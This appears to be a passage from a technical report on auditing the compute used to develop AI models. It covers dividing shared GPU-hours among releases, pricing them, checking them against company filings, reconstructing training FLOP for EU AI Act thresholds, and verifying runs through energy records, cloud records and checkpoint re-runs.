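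Unused capacity usually belongs on a separate line, because spreading it over the releases overstates the compute they needed. The exception is idle time that one release caused. If the developer kept chips free for A's launch and recorded the booking, the auditor can trace those hours to A. Idle time on chips that arrived early for next year's model belongs to neither A nor B.

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An earlier version of the company's share prospectus gave its expected spending as $518 billion or more over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

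When the same chips serve customers by day and train models in the evening, the cost of training depends on how the rent is divided. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic used most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier data centres to serve customers and trained models on some of them in the evening, pausing the training when daytime demand rose. If Anthropic would have rented those chips for its customers anyway, the evening training added almost nothing to the total cost, and one could argue for assigning the whole cost to serving customers. Charging every hour at the same rate would assign a substantial share to training. The GPU-hours are the same under either method, which is a good reason to report them before any dollar figure.

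### Four ways to divide the base model

Each of these rules divides the 92 million shared GPU-hours among the releases and adds each release's share to the hours it used alone. Figures are in millions of GPU-hours.

| Rule for the shared hours | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide equally | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Divide in proportion to own hours | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Charge all to A, considered first | 98 | 2 | 100 |
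| Charge all to B, considered first | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Equal division treats the base model as something both releases needed in full. Dividing by own hours gives a release with three times as many hours of its own three times as much of the base, although its own hours may be unrelated to the share it should bear. With this method, small changes in labelling can also have large effects. If the developer relabels 1 million of A's own hours as shared experiments, B's total rises from 25 million to 28.6 million, even though nobody did any more work on B.

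Charging all the shared compute to the first release matches how some companies think about a product line, where the first product has to justify the investment and later ones need only cover their extra costs. But the result depends on release order, which may be accidental. If the developer had launched B a month before A, this method would have charged B 94 million hours instead of 2 million.

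A developer could also divide shared compute among releases in proportion to their revenue or the number of tokens served to customers. Either method would make a release's compute total depend on how well it sold, so the total could keep changing long after the computing was finished.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages the hours each release adds over every possible order, so the result doesn't depend on which release is counted first. Two releases have only two possible orders. B adds 94 million hours if it comes first and 2 million if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (94 + 2) / 2 = 48 million. A's is (98 + 6) / 2 = 52 million.

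Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two participants that add the same amount in every situation get the same share.
- A participant that never adds anything gets zero.
- If two separate costs are combined, each participant's share of the combined cost is the sum of its shares of the two.

The proof makes the Shapley value more principled than most allocation rules, but its conditions are still choices about what counts as a reasonable division. If every release needs the entire pool, the Shapley value divides the pool equally among them.

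The calculation also requires knowing what each release would have needed on its own. The figure of 94 million for B holds only if B needed the whole base model and all the experiments. If B were a small model that the developer could have built with 40 million hours of shared work, B alone would have taken 42 million hours, and its Shapley value would fall to (42 + 2) / 2 = 22 million. Because the developer never built B alone, there would be no log of those hours, and the auditor would have to rely on an engineer's estimate.

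The result also depends on what counts as one release. If the developer sells A as two products, each with 3 million hours of its own, the Shapley value assigns each of the three releases a third of the shared pool, and B's total falls from 48 million hours to about 32.7 million. A developer could change the result by splitting a product in two, so an auditor should settle the list of releases before doing the calculation.

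### Thomas's case against allocation

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued that this disagreement has no solution. Thomas (1969), in *The allocation problem in financial accounting theory*, concluded that the allocations in companies' accounts are arbitrary. Much of the argument concerned depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine over the years of its use, but it applies equally well to a base model that several releases share. With A and B as the example, it runs as follows:

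1. An allocation has to divide the whole resource, so the shares of A and B must add up to 100 million hours.
2. To be justified, an allocation method must give a single answer, and there must be conclusive grounds for choosing it over other methods.
3. Facts about what each release required do not supply that answer. Alone, A would have needed 98 million hours and B 94 million, which add up to 192 million. Cancelling A would have saved 6 million and cancelling B 2 million, which add up to only 8 million.
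4. Many rules can make the shares add up to 100 million, and all of them fit the evidence. The logs and the finished models would be identical whether B's share was 25 million or 48 million.
5. No observation can therefore show that one of these divisions is right and another wrong.

In a second study, in 1974, Thomas called such allocations "incorrigible", meaning that nobody can verify or refute them, and urged accountants to stop making them. Accountants continued, and *Matching and incorrigibility*, by Grinyer and Kouhy, later described the problem as unresolved and proposed gradual changes to existing practice.

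Thomas seems to be right that an auditor cannot determine from the logs B's share of a base model that both releases needed in full. The argument is weaker for a shared testing service, because an auditor can observe how its chip-hours change with each team's use. It also doesn't apply to hours that only look shared. Suppose that 20 million of the 92 million went to experiments with images, and only A can process images. The auditor can trace those hours to A, leaving 72 million to divide.

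The second premise is also open to challenge. People often need to divide a cost, for instance to set budgets for two teams, and they can have good reasons for choosing a rule without having conclusive ones. A rule that is simple, stable from year to year or hard to manipulate can be worth adopting as a convention, even if nobody believes it gives B's true share.

An auditor can also check whether a developer followed its own rule. Suppose the developer wrote down in January that it would divide base training equally among all releases within 12 months. The auditor can check the document's date, the list of releases, the arithmetic and whether the shares add up to the control total. Evidence can therefore refute a claim such as "B's share is 48 million hours under the developer's stated rule". Fixing the rule early makes it harder to choose the most flattering result afterwards, but a developer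 that knows its plans can still choose a favourable rule in January. Readers also can't compare figures from developers that use different rules.

The auditor can avoid choosing a rule by giving bounds. B's lower bound is the 2 million hours that cancelling it would have saved, and its upper bound is the 94 million that developing it alone would have taken. A's bounds are 6 million and 98 million. Tracing the image experiments to A would raise A's lower bound to 26 million and reduce B's upper bound to 74 million, so better records narrow the range even when they can't give a single number.

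A reader can still tell from bounds this wide that B took more than 1 million hours, but not whether it took more than a quarter of the total. If the auditor also lists the traced hours and the shared pool separately, anyone who needs a single figure can apply a rule for dividing the pool and see how much of the figure depends on that rule.

### Turning GPU-hours into money

Developers and investors often want a cost in dollars, which requires a price per GPU-hour. Even B's own 2 million GPU-hours, which don't have to be divided among models, can be priced in several defensible ways.

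| Price basis | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Market rental | $2.00 | $4.0 million |
| Depreciation plus power, five-year life | $1.25 | $2.5 million |
| Depreciation plus power, three-year life | $2.01 | $4.0 million |
| Internal transfer price | $1.60 | $3.2 million |

The rental price is what an outsider would pay for the same chip time, and it is the basis of the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3. It varies with the contract and the date. The research group Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour when it estimated OpenAI's training costs, which would price B's hours at $3 million to $6 million. Rental prices also rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so work that cost $4 million at the start of the year would have cost $5.2 million by May.

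For a developer that owns its chips, depreciation plus electricity gives an estimate of what the hours cost. The table assumes that each chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, that jobs can use it 80% of the time, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spread over five years, the chip costs about $1.14 per usable hour, and electricity adds 11 cents. The estimate therefore depends much more on the chip's assumed lifetime, which is partly a forecast of when newer chips will make it obsolete, than on electricity. It excludes buildings, financing and cluster staff.

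An *internal transfer price* is what one part of a company charges another. The $1.60 in the table is an invented example. An auditor can check the price against internal invoices, but the two departments may have agreed on it for budgeting or tax reasons rather than to match actual costs. Transfer prices matter most for labs inside large companies, such as Google DeepMind, which use chips that the parent also uses for other businesses.

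A developer may pay different prices for compute at the same time. Anthropic's third-quarter results included $5 billion for short-term computing capacity that was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If model A trained on the more expensive chips only because they were free that week, charging A their full price would overstate its cost relative to model B. Using an average price avoids this, but is not appropriate if the developer bought the short-term capacity specifically for A.

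Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes how Anthropic is also starting to buy chips and install them in rented data centres. This could change its cost per GPU-hour even if its chips do the same amount of work. An auditor comparing releases from before and after such a change should use GPU-hours, or price both releases on the same basis.

### Company accounts as control totals

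Published accounts can provide a control total for cost. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, listed compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year. The Tribune reported that an amended version added a figure of $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the increase over the first nine months as $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. The half-year and third-quarter figures add up to the same amount, so the reported figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from one company's filing.

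An outside accounting firm audits the annual statements in a US prospectus but usually not the interim ones, so the figure for all of 2025 is the better control total. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Before those figures became public, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. The sum of $6.8 billion was about 7% too low. That is a good result for an outside estimate, but one comparison can't establish how accurate the method usually is.

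Suppliers' accounts provide a more independent check. Willison (2026) quotes a May filing in which SpaceX reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that by October the figure in Anthropic's prospectus was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. An auditor comparing the two figures would need the contracts and their amendments, since the filings describe the arrangement at different dates.

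Power capacity offers another check. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to growth from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for the year at $16 billion, which works out to roughly $2 per chip-hour. That is close to the usual rental price, so the power figure and the bill are consistent. Neither covers the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

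Dividing a company's total among releases is much harder. The first step is to separate development from serving customers. Anthropic attributed $2.38 billion of its compute costs in the first half of 2026 to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. The division affects how profitable the company looks, since moving a tenth of the compute bill from development to serving would reduce the share of revenue left after serving costs from 85% to about 80%.

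The accounts also follow calendar periods and contracts, while a release may draw on work from several years. Anthropic records compute expenses as capacity becomes available, so the totals include idle time. An auditor can use the half-year figures to set an upper limit of about $6.6 billion on the cost of all development work in those six months. A release from that period may depend on a base model that the company trained in 2025, and the limit would not cover the cost of that training.

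Labels in the accounts can also mislead, because "research and development" can cover more than compute. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. Epoch AI found that the company split its compute roughly evenly between development and serving customers, which would put development compute at about $8 billion of the $16 billion cloud bill. Staff pay and other costs presumably account for much of the gap between $8 billion and $19 billion. Using the $19 billion as the total for development compute would more than double the $8 billion estimate.

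One accounting assumption added $1 billion to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research cost to $2 billion, which brought the total to about $7 billion. Assuming three years would have added another $1 billion. The reported figures came from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Epoch could not tell how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined the two into $5 billion of development compute.

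Only a small part of that money went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, and used listing documents to estimate shares for two Chinese developers, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They counted a base model only once when several releases used it, and matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later. Z.ai's spending figure covers computing services from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

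AI companies use much of their development compute on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of released ones. How this compute is divided among releases can change which one appears to have taken more. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. The comparison depends on how much of OpenAI's growing research budget is assigned to GPT-5, and company-wide spending figures don't show that share.

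Outsiders struggle to estimate the cost of even a single model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion. The likely range is narrower because the chip count, duration and hourly price are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end. Records of how many chips ran, and for how long, would narrow the range much more than a more precise figure for OpenAI's total spending would.

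## Reconstructing the compute of a training run

The compute of a training run, in FLOP, can be calculated from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. An auditor who has the records for both calculations can compare the results, which is a good way to catch large mistakes. When the results are near a legal threshold, the comparison is often too imprecise to show whether the run crossed it.

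### Starting from the chips

The hardware method is the formula that converts GPU-hours into FLOP, with the GPU-hours split into chips and time. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. In practice, an auditor would:

1. Divide the run into periods in which the number and type of chips stayed the same.
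2. Multiply chips by seconds for each period, using the scheduler's start and end times.
3. Multiply by the chip's peak speed in the number format that the run used. An H100 reaches 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit.
4. Multiply by the utilisation that the run achieved in that period.
5. Add up the periods.

One of the annex's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

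The number of chips and hours comes from logs, and peak speed comes from a data sheet, but utilisation is harder to establish. The usual measure, *model FLOP utilisation*, is the number of calculations the model's design requires each second divided by the chip's peak speed. It excludes calculations that the software repeats to save memory. Monitoring dashboards often use nearly the same name for the share of time the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can score 100% on that measure while performing a fifth of the calculations it could, so using the dashboard figure in the formula could overstate compute fivefold.

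Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the typical range for language models. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Some recent projects are at the bottom of the range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training when the run was going smoothly, and 18% once the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

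The difference can determine whether a training run crosses a legal threshold. The hypothetical developer's 9 million H100-hours exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but come to only 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 20%.

Utilisation and peak speed also have to refer to the same number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports utilisation for 4-bit runs against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is a sensible way to compare speeds. Multiplying that percentage by the much higher 4-bit peak would overstate the compute.

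The hardware method covers everything that ran on the logged chips, whatever the training technique, but nothing that ran elsewhere. *It's All Training* (2026) is a rare published case of reconstruction from scheduler records. It reports 16,044 H100-hours across all Slurm jobs related to its synthetic dataset, of which 6,145 produced the final version. The researchers had not tracked utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20% and estimated 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the final version. They also made 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to get training examples for their helper models. The total excludes those calls, which ran on Google's chips.

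### Starting from the model

The architecture method counts the calculations that training requires. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this *forward pass* takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The *backward pass*, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

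C ≈ 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One model in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens during training, so D is about 10 trillion and the compute is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An auditor who used the size of the dataset as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The formula leaves out *attention*, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models of the time. Its share grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses a fuller formula that adds, for each token,

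12 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × text length

For one example model, which reads 8,192 tokens at a time, including attention adds 29% to the simple count. In the Beam model, which compares tokens only within the same document, attention took about 2%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tokens the model read at a time and which comparisons the software skipped.

A *mixture-of-experts* model has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so N must be the number of *active* parameters. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Using all 16 billion would give 2.4 × 10^23, more than five times as much.

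That mistake would also put the model over another legal threshold, because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Its developers classify it as general-purpose anyway. The hardware method avoids the problem because unused experts take up no chip time. Ciarfaglia and colleagues applied it phase by phase and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter more than the simple formula gives.

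The compute estimate also needs adjusting when training leaves part of a model frozen. Each frozen parameter takes about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, according to Erben and colleagues, because the software doesn't have to calculate how to change it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate the attempts, and the model may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so the formula becomes

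C ≈ 2 × N × (tokens generated) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on)

plus 2 FLOP per parameter per token for any other model that scores the attempts.

Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the most useful quarter of them. Generation takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 2.1 × 10^23. Someone who applied 6 × N × D only to the training tokens would miss more than half of the compute.

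Generation takes an even larger share of the chip-hours. To produce each token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory, and most of the time goes on waiting for that data. By the figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an A100 serving one conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model could generate about 14 tokens a second, which is less than 1% of its peak computing speed. Developers generate many attempts at once to raise utilisation, but it usually stays low. For EngGPT2 it was 21% in pre-training and below 10% in the later stages that involved generation.

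If the 70-billion-parameter model generates at 5% utilisation and trains at 40%, generation takes about 1.6 million H100-hours and training about 150,000. An auditor who applied 40% to all those hours would get 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the true figure. The estimate therefore needs separate lines for generation and training, each with its own utilisation. Developers often run the two on separate groups of chips, which makes them easier to separate in the logs but also easier to leave out.

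Conventions for counting this work are unsettled. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) rightly separates the tokens a model trained on from those it only generated. But for the study's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper's formula gives about 6 × N per token before it multiplies trained tokens by four. It therefore seems to overstate training compute by a factor of about four and generation compute by a factor of about three. An auditor should rebuild such formulas from the forward pass instead of accepting a developer's total.

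### A worked example

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, contains enough information for an outsider to apply both methods. The larger model has 70 billion parameters. Its main training ran in three stages on 512 nodes of the Alps supercomputer, each with four chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The table multiplies the logged hours by the speed the developers reported for each stage and compares the result with that of the simple formula.

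| Stage | Tokens | Logged GPU-hours | Reported speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Hours × speed (10^23 FLOP) | 6 × N × D (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 billion | 324,000 | 325 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1,208 billion | 948,000 | 257 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 403 billion | 231,000 | 195 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,014 billion | 1,503,000 | | 14.2 | 8.5 |

The hardware figure is 68% higher, mostly because it applies the reported speeds to all the logged hours. Those speeds are averages over the longest uninterrupted stretch of each stage. The run had 101 separate stretches, and the logged hours also include starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. At the reported speeds, the tokens would have needed only about 1.02 million GPU-hours, so the chips did no training for roughly a third of the logged time. Multiplying the speeds by 1.02 million hours gives 9.2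 × 10^23 FLOP. This is still 9% above the simple formula's figure, mostly because the formula leaves out attention.

Stage 3 has a smaller inconsistency. Its tokens would have taken 262,000 GPU-hours at the reported speed, but the log records 231,000. The longest stretch must have been slower than the rest of the stage, so its speed is not a reliable average.

The best estimate for the three stages is therefore about 9.2 × 10^23. Using only the logged hours and the usual assumption of 40% utilisation would have given 2.1 × 10^24, but the best estimate implies that utilisation over those hours was about 17%.

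The developers then trained the model on longer texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Their figures imply that the work per token at that length was more than three times what the simple formula gives. This exposes a flaw in the rule in the Commission's annex for when attention is negligible. Under that rule, attention can be ignored if a model's parameters greatly outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in its input. One-twelfth of 262,144 is about 22,000, and almost every language model has more parameters than that. The drafters probably meant to use the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter count, which would make the rule work.

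Apertus 1.5 also started from the weights of an earlier model, which took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Apertus* (2025). With the three stages and about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the longer texts, the total is roughly 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### What agreement between the methods proves

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues put the maximum at about 2. For Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, they found that the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count based on its architecture gave 4.06 × 10^25. This suggests that attention and similar refinements explain only a small part of such gaps, while utilisation and lost time usually explain more.

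Calculating the utilisation at which the methods would agree is a useful way to compare them. *BYOD* (2026) did this for LLaDA, a language model whose developers reported 130,000 GPU-hours. The simple formula predicted 77,519 hours at 40% utilisation, so the reported hours imply a utilisation of 23.9%, which is unremarkable.

The *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens, which implies a utilisation near 5%, low enough to question. The hours may include failed runs or work other than the final training, or the software may have been slow. In any of these cases, assuming a typical utilisation for those hours would greatly overstate the compute used to train the final model.

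One of the Commission's examples has the same problem. The annex estimates that a model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute under the architecture formula, three times as many as in any other example in the annex. The utilisation was probably far below 50%, or the hours included something else, such as running a larger teacher model.

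The two estimates can also agree without being independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens per second by 6 × N and dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that utilisation back into the hardware formula cancels out the peak speed and leaves 6 × N × D, so the two methods will agree even if the developer misstated N. For an independent check, an auditor needs utilisation from another source, such as the chips' performance counters or a short timed run of the same code.

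Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the methods' results as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Such a lenient test would rarely flag an honest developer, but it would also miss one that reported only a fifth of its true compute.

They also recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the lower one. For the three Apertus stages this gives 1.06 × 10^24, about 15% above the corrected figure. When an auditor can find out why two estimates differ, it is better to correct the faulty one than to average them.

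### How the errors combine

The formulas multiply their inputs, so a percentage error in one input causes the same percentage error in the result. If the utilisation estimate is 10% too high, the compute estimate will be too. When the errors in several inputs are small and unrelated, the combined percentage error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose an auditor knows the number of chips to within 2%, the hours to within 5% and utilisation to within 25%. The combined error is

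√(2² + 5² + 25²) ≈ 26%

Halving the error in utilisation would reduce the overall error to 14%, while halving the errors in chips and hours would reduce it only to 25%, so further work on utilisation would improve the estimate most. If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the estimate could be 34% too high or 30% too low.

Adding up several phases can reduce the percentage error, because unrelated mistakes partly cancel. With four equal phases, each uncertain by 20%, the total is uncertain by only 10%. But if the auditor assumed the same utilisation for every phase, an error in that assumption shifts every estimate in the same direction, and the total remains uncertain by 20%. Errors from missing jobs don't cancel, because they can only make the total too low.

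Rounding can also make reported hardware hours inaccurate. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, uses a criterion that requires only one significant figure for hardware hours. A developer that used 1.45 million GPU-hours could meet it by reporting 1 million, though the true number would be 45% higher.

### The 30% margin

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that, in their "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines don't specify how confident a developer must be that the true value lies within that margin.

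If a developer reports 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin extends from 0.595 × 10^25 to 1.105 × 10^25. This range includes the 10^25 threshold, so the estimate can't show whether the model is above or below it. The same is true of any report between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25.

The chance that the model is over the threshold depends on what the 30% error means. The chance is about 12% if the 30% is a 95% range on a normal distribution, and about 28% if it is one standard deviation. An auditor would have to reduce the error to less than 18% for the whole range to fall below the threshold.

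An estimate's actual error can differ greatly from the permitted margin. With the full 30% margin, the range around the estimate of 7.9 × 10^24 for Apertus 1.5 would extend just past the threshold. But most of that figure comes from a known parameter count and a logged token count, so its actual error is probably much smaller. A developer whose estimate is near the threshold should therefore report the error it can justify for each input instead of citing the 30%.

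The Commission can now ask for such justifications. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Energy and cloud records

Both calculations rely mainly on numbers that the developer supplies. Four other kinds of evidence can test them, if somebody kept the right records.

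| Check | What somebody must have saved | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Time-stamped meter readings for the racks or hall | Which job drew the power |
| Cloud provider's records | Each customer's chips, dates and network connections | How much of the rented time went to this run |
| Checkpoint timestamps | Step and token counts, times and file fingerprints | Work that left nothing in the final weights |
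| Re-running segments | Full checkpoints, data order and code | Runs outside the saved chain of checkpoints |

An auditor can use energy as a check by dividing the metered electricity by the power one chip draws, which gives GPU-hours. The power per chip varies widely. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports 0.26 to 0.28 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour for a weather model trained on H100s. The Apertus developers assumed 0.56 for their chips, which combine a GPU with a CPU. Applying their figure to the weather model would recover only about half of its GPU-hours. An auditor should therefore measure the power on the same machines while they run a similar job.

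Published energy figures often provide no check on compute because the developer calculated them from GPU-hours. The Apertus 1.5 report multiplies about 2 million logged GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per GPU to get 1.1 gigawatt-hours, so dividing that energy by 560 watts would only return the logged hours.

*Apertus* reports about 5 gigawatt-hours for the earlier model, which matches 4,096 chips running for 90 days. It also reports roughly 6 million GPU-hours, which would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The two energy figures evidently cover different amounts of time, and neither came from a meter. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, so a calculated figure is enough to comply.

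Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could use cloud companies' records, which a developer can't easily alter. The regulator could judge whether a customer is likely to have carried out a large training run from the number of chips it rented, how long it had them and whether a fast network connected them. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the peak speed of each chip gives an upper limit on the compute used in the run. Data on traffic between the machines could tighten that limit.

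The limit can be very loose. The Apertus 1.5 project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, enough for 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. The main training stages of its two models and their training on longer texts used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 25 times less. Much of the difference is because the GPUs ran below peak speed. The allocation also covered experiments, later training, idle time and other projects.

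A developer can split its work among several cloud companies, so one company's records may cover only part of a run. If the developer owns the data centre, or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the records are not independent. The Commission also cannot easily demand records from data centres outside Europe, which make up about 75% of the total. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer records as proof of compliance. This would work best for a developer whose total rented compute falls below the threshold even at peak speed.

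### Checkpoint timestamps

An auditor can calculate training speed from the time between two checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model are 1,000 steps and three hours apart, each step processed 16 million tokens, and the developer says it used 2,048 H100s. Each chip then processed about 720 tokens a second, or 31% utilisation, which is plausible. If the timestamps were only one hour apart, utilisation would have to be 92%, and the auditor should suspect that the run used more chips than the developer listed or that somebody changed the timestamps.

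File dates are easy to change, and copying a file can reset them. A *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, is a stronger record if the developer deposited it with an outsider during training. A matching hash shows that the checkpoint existed by the date of the deposit and hasn't been altered since, without revealing the weights.

Developers have a practical reason to delete the *optimiser state*, the most useful part of a checkpoint, because it takes up most of the storage. It is a set of running averages that determine how the next training step will change the model. For the larger Apertus model, a checkpoint takes about 1.2 terabytes with the optimiser state and 132 gigabytes without it. The developers kept the full version only at the end of each phase. Saving one for every 16 billion tokens of the main training would have taken about 150 terabytes, compared with 17 for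 the weights alone. The smaller files are enough to check dates and speed, but not to repeat the training exactly.

Data can also be lost. Automatic clean-up rules on the supercomputer deleted parts of the Apertus training data midway through the project. The team could recreate the missing data only because it had kept the scripts that prepared each dataset.

### Re-running parts of the training

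With full checkpoints, an auditor can repeat a small part of the run. In *proof-of-learning*, a method from 2021, the developer saves regular checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor must allow some tolerance. Researchers later found ways to produce fake records that pass the test using less compute than real training.

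Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make such forgery harder by fixing the order of events. The developer records a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data, and only then does a random draw determine which segments the verifier will repeat. If a share s of the segments is fake, repeating k of them will catch at least one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

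To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that faked 10% of the segments, a verifier would need to repeat 29 segments. If the developer faked only 1%, the verifier would need to repeat 299.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, at least 140,000 times smaller than the larger Apertus model. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. That would be too much compute for a frontier model, but repeating segments alone takes little. If each segment were a ten-thousandth of the main Apertus training, repeating 29 of them would take about 4,400 GPU-hours. It is not known whether the tolerances would still work on thousands of chips.

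*OVIG* (2026) proposes a similar check in which the developer commits to its checkpoints only after training ends. The auditor can still be sure that the developer didn't change them after learning which segments would be repeated. But the commitment doesn't show when the work took place, so it is a weaker substitute for a record made at the time.

Proof-of-learning guards against someone who claims to have done more training than they did. A developer near a legal threshold has an incentive to claim less. Repeating segments of the run gives good evidence that at least the listed training took place, but the developer may have left other training off the list.

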